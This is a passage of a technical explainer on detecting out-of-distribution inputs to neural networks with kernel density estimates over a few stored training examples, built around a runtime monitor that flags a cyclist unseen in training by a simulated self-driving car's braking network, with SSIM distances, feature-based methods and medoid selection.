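# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with kernel density estimates over a few stored training examples

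## How stored training examples can flag unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when a machine-learning system has received an input unlike its training data. Neural networks often get such inputs wrong, usually without any outward sign of error. One kind of detector stores a small number of real training examples and flags a new input when too few of them are close to it. A group at the University of Pennsylvania built such a detector for self-driving cars in 2022. A crash in their simulator best illustrates the problem they wanted to solve.

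*Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2022) tests a car with an emergency braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network uses camera video to estimate the distance to whatever is in front, and a controller uses that distance and the car's speed to decide when to brake. The network had learned from daytime scenes with at most slight rain, all with another car in front. The system stopped at a safe distance from a car ahead, but when the researchers replaced that car with a cyclist, it hit the cyclist in all 27 runs, which used different types of bicycle in different positions.

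A monitor could have detected that the frames had changed, because nothing in the training images looked like a person on a bicycle. It could not simply have checked the distance estimate, since the car relies on that estimate to know the distance. Detecting the change was hard because the road and weather were familiar, so only one patch of the picture was different. The cyclist became visible to a human viewer only at time step 20, about one second into the run at the camera's 20 frames per second, and the monitor had to detect that patch and raise the alarm before the impact.

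An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it does not. For the braking network, the distribution covers which scenes occur (daytime, slight rain, cars in front) and how often each occurs. A *runtime monitor* is a separate program that checks each input or output of a network while the network is in use and can raise an alarm.

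Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, describe the common response to an alarm as "detect and abstain", meaning that the network makes no decision on inputs the detector has flagged. They would rather have systems recover from the shift, which is understandable because a car at speed still needs someone or something to drive it. Yang and colleagues leave the car's response open because the right one depends on the situation.

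The monitor also has to learn from normal data, because nobody can collect examples of every way a road might be strange. *A review of novelty detection* calls this task "one-class classification", in which one builds a model of what is normal and flags whatever departs from it.

### Why density, when the network already has a confidence

Many classifiers put a probability on their own answer, and it is tempting to use that as the alarm. A small example in Bishop (1995), *Neural Networks*, which the computer scientist Christopher Bishop gives for a different purpose, makes the trouble visible. Take inputs that are single numbers and come from two classes, each with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of the same width σ, centred on μ₁ and μ₂. The correct probability that x belongs to class 1 is then

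1 / (1 + exp(−a)), where a = wx + w₀ and w = (μ₁ − μ₂)/σ².

If the centres are at 1 and −1, σ is 1 and the classes are equally common, then a is 2x. At x = 1, the centre of class 1, the probability of class 1 is 0.88. At x = 10, nine standard deviations from the centre of class 1 and eleven from the centre of class 2, it is 0.999999998. The formula is correct as long as x has to belong to one of the two classes, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that x belongs to neither.

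Bishop discusses rejecting inputs whose largest class probability is low. This rule rejects inputs near x = 0, where the classes overlap and are about equally likely, but it accepts x = 10.

*Density*, by contrast, falls from about 0.23 at x = 1 to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ at x = 10 in the example. The density of the training data at x is roughly the probability that an input falls in a small neighbourhood of x, divided by the size of that neighbourhood.

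There is a reason to expect low density and bad outputs to go together. Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error over the training examples, so an error in a crowded region costs a lot and an error in an empty region costs next to nothing. What the network does in the empty region is mostly an accident of the fitting. (It may still do something sensible there. Low density means that the training data give no grounds for counting on it.)

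This way of checking a network goes back to *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994), a paper from a September 1993 conference in Amsterdam. Industrial users were wary of neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of error, studied how an input's novelty relates to the output's reliability, and gave a procedure for measuring novelty.

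His test case was estimating how much of the flow in an offshore pipeline is oil. Offshore platforms send oil, water and gas down the same pipe to save the expense of separating them at sea, so the amount of oil has to be measured from outside the pipe. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) explains that modelling such a system from first principles is often difficult or impossible, while a statistical model needs only enough labelled data. It also notes that the measurement matters for managing the reservoir and at the point where the oil passes to a new owner.

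Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, credit Bishop with first using a likelihood threshold to detect OOD inputs. By their account, he fitted a model to four classes of data, with 16 numbers describing each input, and successfully detected data from a fifth class. They suspect that the small number of dimensions may have helped, or that the success was a coincidence. Later researchers tried the same rule with deep generative models, which are networks that learn the distribution of whole images, and found that these models often gave *higher* likelihoods to OOD images than to in-distribution ones. There is a good argument for monitoring the density of inputs, but it is hard to estimate for camera images, which contain far more than 16 numbers.

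### The kernel density estimate

The simplest estimator needs no training at all. A *kernel density estimate* (KDE) puts a bump on every known example and adds up the bumps:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ K( D(x, sᵢ) / h )

Here x is the new input, and the sum runs over the n training examples s₁ to sₙ. D(x, sᵢ) is the distance between x and the i-th example. The *bandwidth* h sets how far each example's influence extends. K is the *kernel*, a function that is largest at distance zero and decreases as the distance grows. The sum is therefore large when many examples are near x and close to zero when none are.

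Two kernels matter here. Scaled so that each peaks at 1, and with u standing for the distance D, they are

- Gaussian: exp(−(u/h)²/2)
- Epanechnikov: 1 − (u/h)² for u up to h, and zero beyond

The Gaussian kernel never reaches zero, so every training example contributes to the density estimate for every input, however distant. The Epanechnikov kernel is zero at distances beyond h. Yang and colleagues chose it for this cut-off because they thought that, past some point, the distance between two images is no longer meaningful.

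In a case small enough to work by hand, the inputs are single numbers, the three training examples are 1, 2 and 6, and h is 2. A new input at x = 2.5 is 1.5, 0.5 and 3.5 away from them. With the Epanechnikov kernel, the first example contributes 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375 and the second contributes 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375. The third contributes nothing because it is more than 2 away. The contributions sum to 1.375, so their average is about 0.46. The rest of the table shows the same calculation for two other inputs.

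| New input x | Distance to nearest example | f(x), Epanechnikov | f(x), Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 0.11 |

A threshold of 0.2 would flag x = 9 under either kernel and pass the other two. The input at 6, in the middle row, coincides exactly with a training example but scores lower than the input at 2.5, which matches nothing exactly but has two neighbours. A detector that used only the distance to the nearest example would reverse this ranking. The approach raises the question of whether a rare but known input should look more suspicious than a common one, which the formula does not settle.

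Because the kernel's peak is fixed at 1, f(x) always lies between 0 and 1 and is only proportional to a density. Dividing the Epanechnikov scores in this example by 4h/3 would give a curve with an area of one and turn 0.46 into 0.17. The divisor is the same for every x, so it doesn't change the ranking, and a detector can skip the division as long as its threshold is on the same scale as the scores.

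### From the whole training set to a few memories

The formula uses all n training examples, so a monitor that applied it as written would have to store the entire training set on board and measure the distance to every item in it for each new frame. The braking system's training set had 4,488 images, which is under four minutes of video at 20 frames per second; an hour of video would contain 72,000. The detector that Yang and colleagues built took about 21 milliseconds per frame to compare against 145 stored images. At the same rate, comparing against all 4,488 would take around 660 milliseconds, and a new frame arrives every 50. This extrapolation is crude, since graphics processors handle large batches more efficiently than small ones, but it would have to overstate the time by a factor of 13 for the full estimate to fit between frames.

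But most of those images are nearly repeats of one another, because consecutive frames from a moving car differ very little. Yang and colleagues start from the intuition that real camera and LiDAR (laser range-finder) data fall into clusters, so one good representative can stand in for many examples. They call this representative a *memory*. It is a real training example, kept because it is typical of the examples around it.

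Before the car drives, a program picks memories from the training set until every training example lies close to one of them, tries swaps to improve the selection, and records how many examples each memory represents. On the braking data, this left 145 memories under one setting and 36 under a looser one. As the car drives, the monitor measures each new frame's distance to the memories, using a measure of image similarity that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. It places an Epanechnikov kernel on each of the nearest few memories and adds up the contributions, giving more weight to memories that represent more examples. If the resulting density falls below a threshold α, the monitor marks the frame as OOD. It raises the alarm once at least τ of the last W frames are marked, for instance five of the last ten (half a second of video).

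Because every memory is an actual image, a person can see what the monitor compared a frame with. For a familiar frame, the closest memory serves as the explanation. For the frame with the cyclist, the system found the closest memory and coloured the pixels that differed most in red, which were those around the bicycle. Averaging the images in a cluster would also have produced a representative, but an average of two street scenes generally doesn't show a real street.

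Yang and colleagues had a second reason for working from stored examples. As far as they knew, all earlier detectors for camera-driven systems of this kind depended on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. Such networks often need careful tuning by hand, and a badly trained one makes a bad detector. The memory method has no extra network to train, although the researchers had to choose its settings (α, W, τ and the spacing of the memories) by trial. In *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (2024), Yang, Kaur and colleagues kept the memories but replaced the density estimate with a score based on distance to them.

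### How to score a detector

A *false positive* is an in-distribution input that the detector flags as OOD, and a *false negative* is an OOD input that it does not flag. Yang and colleagues count both over whole runs of the car rather than single frames, so their rates cannot be compared directly with rates from tests on separate images.

Both errors depend on the threshold. Raising α makes the monitor miss fewer OOD inputs but flag more in-distribution ones. Two common measures handle this differently. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The *FPR95* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

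The name FPR95 is confusing because "FPR" stands for false positive rate, but the measure counts what the paragraph above calls false negatives. The name comes from a convention in which "positive" means in-distribution. Accepting 95% of normal frames may also be too low a standard for a detector in a car. The detector would flag the other 5%, which at 20 frames per second means wrongly flagging an average of one frame every second on an ordinary road.

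## How similarity between two inputs is measured

The density estimate depends on a new frame x only through D(x, sᵢ), its distance to each stored example sᵢ. Two frames at the same distances from all the stored examples get the same density, even if one contains a cyclist and the other doesn't. The choice of D therefore determines which changes the monitor can flag.

The simplest way to compare two images is to average the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2012), in *On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index*, grant that this is quick to compute and mathematically convenient, but call it an extremely poor guide to how different two images look to a person. Yang and colleagues wanted a distance closer to human judgement and chose the structural similarity index (SSIM). Engineers use SSIM to rate damaged copies of a picture,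 such as blurred or compressed ones, against the original. The comparison is harder for a monitor, because a stored training image and a new frame come from different moments and may not line up pixel for pixel.

### The SSIM distance

SSIM compares two images A and B through small windows at matching positions, typically 11 by 11 pixels with the central pixels counting most. In each window, let μ be the mean brightness, s the standard deviation of the brightness, and s_AB the covariance between the two images. Three terms compare the windows:

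- luminance: (2μ_A μ_B + ε₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + ε₁)
- contrast: (2s_A s_B + ε₂) / (s_A² + s_B² + ε₂)
- structure: (s_AB + ε₃) / (s_A s_B + ε₃)

Luminance equals 1 when the windows are equally bright on average, and contrast equals 1 when their brightness varies by the same amount. Structure is essentially a correlation, equal to 1 when light and dark fall in the same places and close to −1 when one window is the negative of the other. The small constants ε keep the fractions stable in dark or blank windows.

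If ε₃ is half of ε₂, contrast times structure simplifies to S₂ = (2s_AB + ε₂) / (s_A² + s_B² + ε₂). Writing S₁ for luminance, the window's SSIM is S₁ × S₂, and the average over all windows is the score for the pair of images. (The window scores before averaging are also what Yang and colleagues use to colour the unfamiliar pixels red.)

1 − SSIM is 0 for identical images, but it is not a true distance because it breaks the *triangle inequality*, the rule that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. For example, three blank windows with brightness 50, 100 and 150 have no variation to compare, so S₂ is 1 for each pair and only luminance matters. Ignoring ε₁, 1 − SSIM is 0.20 between the first two windows, 0.08 between the last two, and 0.40 between the first and last. The first two values add up to 0.28, which is less than 0.40.

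Brunet and colleagues repaired this by taking square roots. They proved that d₁ = √(1 − S₁) and d₂ = √(1 − S₂) each obey the triangle inequality, and so does the combination

D₂ = √(d₁² + d₂²) = √(2 − S₁ − S₂).

For the three blank windows, the distances become 0.45, 0.28 and 0.63. The detour is now 0.72, longer than the direct distance of 0.63, so the triangle inequality holds. It also holds when D₂ is averaged over the windows, because a sum of true distances is a true distance.

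The repaired version is close to SSIM but not identical. On 1,700 distorted images, Brunet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.967 between the two. The correlation was 0.994 on the most common distortions, such as noise, blur and compression, which hardly change the average brightness. The match is weaker when brightness changes. In an earlier conference paper, *A Class of Image Metrics Based on the Structural Similarity Quality Index*, the same three researchers compressed a photograph of a boat and added a brightness ramp across it. Every version of the distance located the same damage as SSIM, but none gave brightness and structure quite the same relative weight as SSIM does. This weighting matters for a camera on a car because the light changes all day. Yang and colleagues adopt the repaired distance and leave the details to Brunet and colleagues, who offer a family of versions with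 adjustable weights.

### Why the triangle inequality matters

The practical use of a true distance is that the monitor can rule out some memories without comparing them with the frame. Suppose it has measured the distance from the new frame x to one memory mᵢ, and a table made before the drive holds the distances between memories. (For 145 memories that table has 10,440 entries.) The triangle inequality then gives a lower limit on the distance to any other memory mⱼ:

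D(mⱼ, x) ≥ |D(mᵢ, mⱼ) − D(mᵢ, x)|

By the triangle inequality, the distance d(x, mⱼ) from an input x to a stored example mⱼ is at least d(m₁, mⱼ) − d(x, m₁). If this lower bound exceeds the bandwidth h, the kernel centered on mⱼ is zero at x, and the monitor can skip mⱼ. Suppose h is 0.3 and x is 0.1 from m₁. A stored example 0.6 from m₁ must be at least 0.5 from x, so the monitor skips it. A stored example 0.35 from m₁ could be as close as 0.25 to x, so the monitor has to measure its distance from x.

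The rule for skipping stored examples can fail with plain 1 − SSIM. Suppose mᵢ, x and mⱼ are blank windows with brightness 50, 100 and 150, and h is 0.1. The rule subtracts the distance between mᵢ and x from the distance between mᵢ and mⱼ, which gives 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. Because this is greater than h, the rule skips mⱼ, although its actual distance from x is only 0.08. Omitting this close neighbour makes the density estimate too low, which could cause a false alarm.

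The rule comes from a 1975 search algorithm by Fukunaga and Narendra. To find the k nearest memories, the monitor replaces h with the distance to the k-th nearest memory it has found so far. Yang and colleagues present the rule as a possible speed-up but don't count the skipped memories, so it is unclear how much time it saves. Reducing the number of memories from 145 to 36 cut the time per frame from 21 milliseconds to 6, nearly in proportion, as one would expect if the monitor skipped few of them. Skipping memories one at a time also loses the efficiency of processing them in large batches on a graphics processor.

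### Laser scans as images

Yang and colleagues also used the SSIM distance on a small racing car that steers by LiDAR alone. Its sensor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along 1,081 rays spread over 270 degrees, and the steering network uses 21 of them. SSIM compares two-dimensional images, so the researchers turned each scan into an image by repeating its single row of 21 numbers.

The copied rows are identical, so they add no information. Each window has the same mean, variance and covariance as the part of the single row it covers, and the result is a one-dimensional SSIM. "Luminance" now compares the average distance to the walls, "contrast" how much that distance varies, and "structure" where the near and far readings fall. The danger in this test was a shiny wall, which deflects the laser and makes the sensor report open space. One false reading is a twenty-first of the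 scan, a far larger share than a distant cyclist takes up in a photograph, so averaging is less likely to hide it. But the argument for SSIM was that it agrees with human eyesight, which doesn't apply to range readings. A plain difference between the two scans might have worked as well.

### Distances between a network's features

Two images can be compared by their *features* instead of their pixels. Features are the numbers a neural network computes from an image before producing its output. In an image network, each layer's features are divided into channels, and each channel is a grid of values for how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position.

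Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, built a density estimate on features. They average each channel over its grid, which leaves one number per channel for every image. They then make a separate one-dimensional KDE for each channel in each layer:

p(x) = (1/N) Σ exp( −(f(x) − f(xᵢ))² / σ² )

Here f(x) is the channel's average for the new image, and the sum runs over N = 5,000 randomly chosen training images, which serve as the kernel centres. Using other values of N changed the results little. Each channel has its own kernel width σ, set from the distances between neighbouring training values.

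The method produces one density per channel, often hundreds in total. A logistic regression combines them into a weighted sum. Learning the weights requires examples of unfamiliar images. Erdil and colleagues made these by slightly altering the training images in the direction that most increased the network's error, and used no real out-of-distribution images in training.

The tests used networks that classify CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of 32-by-32-pixel photographs with 10 and 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution photographs, the method accepted between 3.8% and 8.4% of out-of-distribution photographs, while a detector based on the network's highest class probability accepted 26% to 28%. The CIFAR-100 tests also separated the effect of the kernel density estimate (KDE) from the effect of treating each channel alone, by comparing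 the KDE with a Gaussian and single-channel densities with one density for a whole layer. The table gives the percentage of out-of-distribution photographs accepted at the 95% threshold (FPR95).

| OOD images | Whole layer, Gaussian | Whole layer, KDE | Single channels, Gaussian | Single channels, KDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 15.5 | 24.1 | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 24.3 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 7.6 |
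| LSUN (scenes) | 28.7 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 29.5 | 33.5 | 7.5 | 6.1 |

Most of the gain came from the single channels. Averaged over the four rows, switching from layers to channels took the Gaussian from 24.5% to 9.6%, and the KDE then shaved off less than one point more. On whole layers the KDE was mostly worse than the Gaussian, as one would expect when there are many dimensions to fill. (On CIFAR-10, though, KDE on whole layers did slightly better than KDE on channels.)

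Estimating a separate density for each channel can miss unusual combinations of values. Suppose two channels always agree in training, both 0 in half the images and both 1 in the other half. An image with 0 in one channel and 1 in the other is unlike any training image, but it gets the same score as a normal one because each value is common in its own channel. Erdil and colleagues rely on the logistic regression to account for dependence between channels, but no weighted sum of the separate densities can do that in this example.

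They also compared features with pixels directly, on brain scans. With a network trained to outline tissues in scans from the Human Connectome Project, the feature method reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.97 on scans from two other sites and on a different type of scan. A KDE on the raw pixels, similar to Bishop's 1994 method, reached only 0.17 to 0.62. A score of 0.17 means the unfamiliar scans usually looked *more* normal than the normal ones. With another training set, the pixel KDE reached 0.76 to 0.93, still worse than the features. The test sets had only 21 patients each, and raw pixel differences are cruder than SSIM, so these results are only weak evidence against the SSIM distance in particular.

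### Features from large pretrained models

Erdil and colleagues took features from the network they were monitoring, which was the natural choice in 2020. A monitor can now use features from a model trained on a far larger and more varied collection of images.

In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several vision foundation models without further training. The best was DINOv2, which is trained on images without labels. Using only the distance to nearby training examples in its feature space, they got an average FPR95 of 29.3% on four standard test sets for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Surprisingly, the average was only 8.9% on two sets chosen to be harder. A model trained to match images with captions averaged 54.2% on the standard sets and 77.2% on the harder ones.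 Training DINOv2 further on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four standard sets.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares two detectors across 59 combinations of model and task. One fits a single Gaussian to all the features. The other trains a small diffusion model on the features, uses it to score how typical each input is, and fits a KDE to the scores. Both detectors improved with better features, and the gap between them almost vanished for the largest models. With features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the diffusion detector reached an AUROC of 0.943 at telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, close to what earlier work had achieved by retraining the whole network with labels. If this holds generally, the choice of features matters more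 than the choice of density estimate.

### A new object that fills few pixels

Street scenes are harder than CIFAR photographs because the unfamiliar part may be tiny, and averaging over windows dilutes its effect. No window can have a D₂ above √3, about 1.73, so an object that touches 2% of the windows adds at most 0.035 to the average. In Yang and colleagues' stricter setting, a training frame could lie up to 0.2 from the memory that first covered it, so ordinary variation can be larger than the object's contribution.

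Their monitor still flagged the cyclist in all 27 runs with 145 memories, and in 25 of 27 with 36. One likely reason is that the cyclist replaced a car, so the missing car changed the image too. They didn't test a pedestrian stepping out beside a car, which would be a harder test.

Comparing features can also dilute a small object, as when Erdil and colleagues average each channel over the whole image. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested whole-image features on street scenes that were unchanged except for strange objects painted in by a generative model. At the FPR95 threshold, detectors using DINOv2's features missed 63% to 80% of these images, depending on the model's size and the density estimate. With features from Grounding DINO, a model trained to find objects named in text, detectors missed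 2% when they used a normalizing flow (a network that learns a density), but 83% when they used the average similarity to the training images, which is the closest of the tested scores to a kernel density estimate.

The choice of detector mattered a great deal here, contrary to what Barkley and colleagues found. They used newer models and mostly pictures of one main subject, and each result may be right for the kind of image tested.

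A more direct remedy is to compare pieces of the image. DINOv2 produces a feature vector for every patch of 14 by 14 pixels. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a method that stores all the patches from a few normal images and gives each patch p of a new image the score

d(p) = min over stored patches q of (1 − cos(p, q)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The result is a map, in which one strange patch stands out however ordinary the rest is. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise scores DINOv2's patch features one at a time, with a small trained classifier, so that normal surroundings have less influence on the verdict about a small object.

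Comparing images patch by patch takes more storage and computation. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 256 patches, so 145 memories would become 37,120 stored vectors, and each frame would need about 9.5 million comparisons. A problem that is harder to solve is that a distant child may be smaller than one patch.

### A harmless change of light

Suppose the sun comes out and every pixel gets 20% brighter. The structure term stays at 1, but luminance and contrast both fall to 0.984, so D₂ is about 0.18 in every window and on average. The object covering 2% of the windows could add at most a fifth of that. Halving the brightness gives a D₂ of 0.63. Lowering the weight on luminance only partly reduces this effect, because contrast changes too.

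Faint noise can affect D₂ more than a large change in brightness. With the customary constants, D₂ is about 0.68 between two pictures of the same blank wall, each with its own noise (a standard deviation of 5 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255), which is more than for halving the brightness of a textured scene. Yang and colleagues expected SSIM to make the monitor robust to random noise, and it may do so on richly textured scenes. *Understanding SSIM* (Nilsson, 2020) warns more generally that the index can give unexpected and even undefined results in realistic cases.

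An alarm on a brighter or foggier frame is false if the monitored network can cope with that frame. Yang and colleagues treated night and fog as shifts to detect, and their monitor detected all 27 runs of each. They measured false alarms on 26 runs under the same conditions as the training data, so we don't know how often the monitor would flag a change of light that the braking network handles well.

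In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers deliberately design networks whose predictions don't change under mild shifts in the input. They argue that a network that keeps working under such shifts is often better than a detector that flags them. Some features do tolerate light fog. In the tests by Keser and colleagues, DINOv2 accepted 83% to 92% of lightly fogged street scenes as in-distribution, while Grounding DINO with a normalizing flow accepted 36% to 42%. The benchmark counts this as a failure of DINOv2, but accepting these scenes would be better for a car that drives well in light fog.

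Keser and colleagues checked whether a network that labels every pixel made more errors on unfamiliar images. They ranked street scenes from India by familiarity, as scored by a monitor trained on Cityscapes, a set of European street scenes. The network scored 49.4 out of 100 for overlap with the correct labels on the most familiar quarter, compared with 43.6 on the full set, so familiarity predicted accuracy, but not very strongly.

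### Different inputs with the same features

If a network maps a new image to the same features as a stored training example, the distance between them in feature space is zero, and no kernel or threshold can tell them apart. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector that measured distance in the classifier's feature space got an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it hadn't learned to. Similarly, a braking network trained only on following cars has never had to tell cyclists from cars.

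The SSIM distance can't fail in this way, because it doesn't depend on anything the network has learned. But it would hardly help the dog detector, because it would place most new photographs of cats, as well as a new photograph of a dog, far from every stored cat photograph. Pixel comparison can work for the braking system because its frames come from one simulator and one camera position, so a normal frame resembles an earlier one.

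Pretrained features lessen the problem. On real photographs of objects in the road, Keser and colleagues found that a detector using nearest-neighbour distances in the monitored network's own features missed 78% of the unfamiliar images. A detector using features from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, missed 36% with the same network architecture, but it also used a different density model.

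To estimate how much better features could improve detection, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ordinary ImageNet features from unfamiliar ones. They gave it labelled examples of both, which a real monitor would not have. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's error stayed above 5% on a difficult test set. They call this error irreducible, which slightly overstates the result, because a classifier with a curved boundary might do better.

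They also found that even with richer features, a distance computed over all the features includes many that are irrelevant to the novelty being detected. In four ImageNet networks, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the useful directions differed between kinds of unfamiliar image, so an engineer would have to know what the car would encounter before choosing them.

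## Choosing which training examples to store

Whatever distance the monitor uses, the kernels on its few stored examples must add up to roughly the density that kernels on all the thousands of training images would give.

### Why medoids and not averages

The usual way to summarise a large data set is k-means clustering, which sorts the examples into clusters and represents each cluster by its average. Yang and colleagues avoid it partly because an average of images may not show a real scene and so explains nothing, and partly because outliers pull the average towards them. If a cluster contains the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, its average is 10, which is not close to any of them. The *medoid* is the member of a cluster with the smallest total distance to the other members. In this cluster the medoid is 3, whose distances to the other members add up to 41, compared with 42 for both 2 and 4.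 Moving the outlier from 40 to 400 would raise the average to 82 but leave the medoid at 3.

Choosing medoids over averages sacrifices some closeness to the examples they represent. For instance, the SSIM distance between two images with the same brightness and contrast but unrelated textures is 1, while their pixel average, an unrecognisable blur, is only 0.58 from each. The reasons to use medoids are therefore explanation and resistance to outliers.

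A good set of memories leaves every training example close to at least one of them. Yang and colleagues measure this with the cost

Cost(M) = Σ minⱼ D(mⱼ, sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the n training examples and each term is the distance from an example sᵢ to its nearest memory. The classic method for reducing this cost, Partitioning Around Medoids, takes on the order of n²r² steps in its plain form, where r is the number of memories. For 4,488 images and 145 memories that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps. Yang and colleagues use a cheaper search, which starts from a rough set of memories and then improves it.

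### The covering step

The rough set comes from a short procedure:

1. Put all the training examples on a list.
2. Pick an example from the list at random and store it as a memory.
3. Remove from the list every example closer than d to the new memory, including the memory itself.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

Every round removes at least one example, so the procedure always ends. In the worst case it stores the whole training set.

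The engineer chooses the covering distance d, and d and the data then determine the number of memories. Yang and colleagues prefer this to choosing the number directly because nobody knows in advance how many kinds of scene a data set contains, but an engineer can judge how far apart two images may be and still look alike.

Random picking is less wasteful than it sounds. No two of these memories are closer than d, because step 3 would have removed the later one before it could be picked. It follows that the procedure never stores more memories than the smallest set that would cover the data at a distance of d/2. (Each member of that smaller-distance set can have only one memory within d/2 of it, since two would be less than d apart.)

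On the braking data, d = 0.2 gave 145 memories and d = 0.3 gave 36. This fourfold drop for a 1.5-fold increase in distance is what one would expect if the data varied in three or four independent ways, although two settings are too few for a real estimate. In the 2024 version, Yang and colleagues used only about 2,000 of the images and still got 141 memories at d = 0.2. The count therefore seems to depend on how varied the scenes are and hardly at all on the number of frames. This supports the intuition that driving images fall into clusters, at least for one simulator and one kind of road.

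### Improving the set by swaps

A randomly picked example covers its neighbours but may not be central among them. To find more central examples, Yang and colleagues adapt CLARANS (Clustering Large Applications based upon Randomized Search), a clustering algorithm by Raymond Ng and Jiawei Han. The program swaps one memory for a training example outside the set, recomputes the objective function and keeps the swap if the value has fallen. After a fixed number of attempts, it reruns the covering step and starts again. At the end, it returns the set with the lowest value it has found. (The 2022 pseudocode records the lowest value but omits the line that saves the corresponding set, which the 2024 pseudocode adds.) With 145 memories and 4,488 images, there are about 630,000 possible swaps, so the program tries only a sample. Learning the memories from 2,000 images took about 10 minutes.

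The covering step can produce a different number of memories on each restart. More memories usually give a lower objective value, so choosing the set with the lowest value favours restarts that happened to begin with more memories.

More seriously, the swaps can undo the covering. Suppose ten training examples lie at 0, ten at 2 and one at 5, and d is 2.5. The covering step stores one example from 0 or 2, and it always stores the one at 5 because no other example is within 2.5 of it. If the memories are at 0 and 5, the distances from the examples to their nearest memories add up to 20. Replacing the memory at 5 with one at 2 lowers this total to 3, so the program makes the swap. The example at 5 is then 3 away from its nearest memory, which is more than d.

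The algorithm doesn't check whether a swap leaves an example farther than d from every memory. An engineer who wants to keep every example within d of a memory could reject such swaps, or rerun the covering step at the end on any examples left uncovered.

### One weighted centre for many neighbours

The idea of using one kernel to represent a whole cluster comes from *Scalable kernel density estimation-based local outlier detection over large data streams* (Qin, Cao and colleagues, 2019). Kernel centres that are close together contribute almost equally to the density at any given point, so computing each contribution separately is mostly redundant. Qin, Cao and colleagues replace the cluster with one *abstract kernel centre*, weighted by the number of points in the cluster. Their centres are averages, which is reasonable for records of a few numbers. Yang and colleagues keep the weights but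 use medoids as the centres.

Qin and colleagues built a detector called KELOS on this idea. It reads a stream of data in windows and adds each new point to the nearest cluster if the point lies within a set radius of that cluster's centre. Otherwise the point starts a new cluster.

They tested it on three labelled data sets. HTTP contains 567,479 network connections, some of them intrusions. Yahoo A1 contains 94,866 measurements of real traffic to Yahoo's services, in which the company's experts marked the anomalies. Yahoo A2 contains 142,101 synthetic measurements. If a window contains ten true outliers, precision is the share of true outliers among the ten points that the detector ranks as most unusual. The table gives each method's highest precision, in percent, across different numbers of neighbours. KDEOS is an earlier outlier detector based on kernel density, and LOF (local outlier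 factor) is a standard method based on distances to neighbours.

| Method | Kernel centres | HTTP | Yahoo A1 | Yahoo A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KELOS | Weighted cluster centres | 93.4 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| KDEOS | Every point | 86.9 | 64.2 | 75.1 |
| KDEOS, sampled | Uniform 10% sample | 87.4 | 37.4 | 74.9 |
| LOF | None | 87.1 | 66.0 | 75.1 |

Weighted centres beat uniform sampling by 6 points on HTTP and by 30 on Yahoo A1. But KELOS also beat the detector that placed a kernel on every point. A summary of the data would not normally do better than the data, so some of the gain must come from other differences between the two systems. For instance, KELOS has its own outlier score, which compares the density at a point with the densities at the nearest kernel centres and measures the gap in standard deviations.

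Comparing KDEOS with its sampled version isolates the effect of sampling. Sampling lowered the score by 27 points on Yahoo A1 and by almost nothing on the other two sets. Qin and colleagues attribute the drop to the small size of the Yahoo sets, which a sample may not represent. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the windows were almost the same size on A1 (1,415 points) and A2 (1,412), and sampling did no harm on A2. The sampled detector also had fewer centres than KELOS on A1, so part of the 30-point gap may reflect the number of centres rather than how the system chose them.

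Precision also depended on cluster size. On HTTP, it was highest at a radius of about 0.1 and declined gradually as the radius grew, because the centre of a wide cluster represents its outer members poorly.

### How far the density can move

How much can the density at x change when memories replace the full training set? A short calculation gives an upper limit. Let qⱼ be the number of training examples whose nearest memory is mⱼ, and weight each memory by its share qⱼ/n:

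g(x) = Σ (qⱼ/n) K( D(x, mⱼ) / h )

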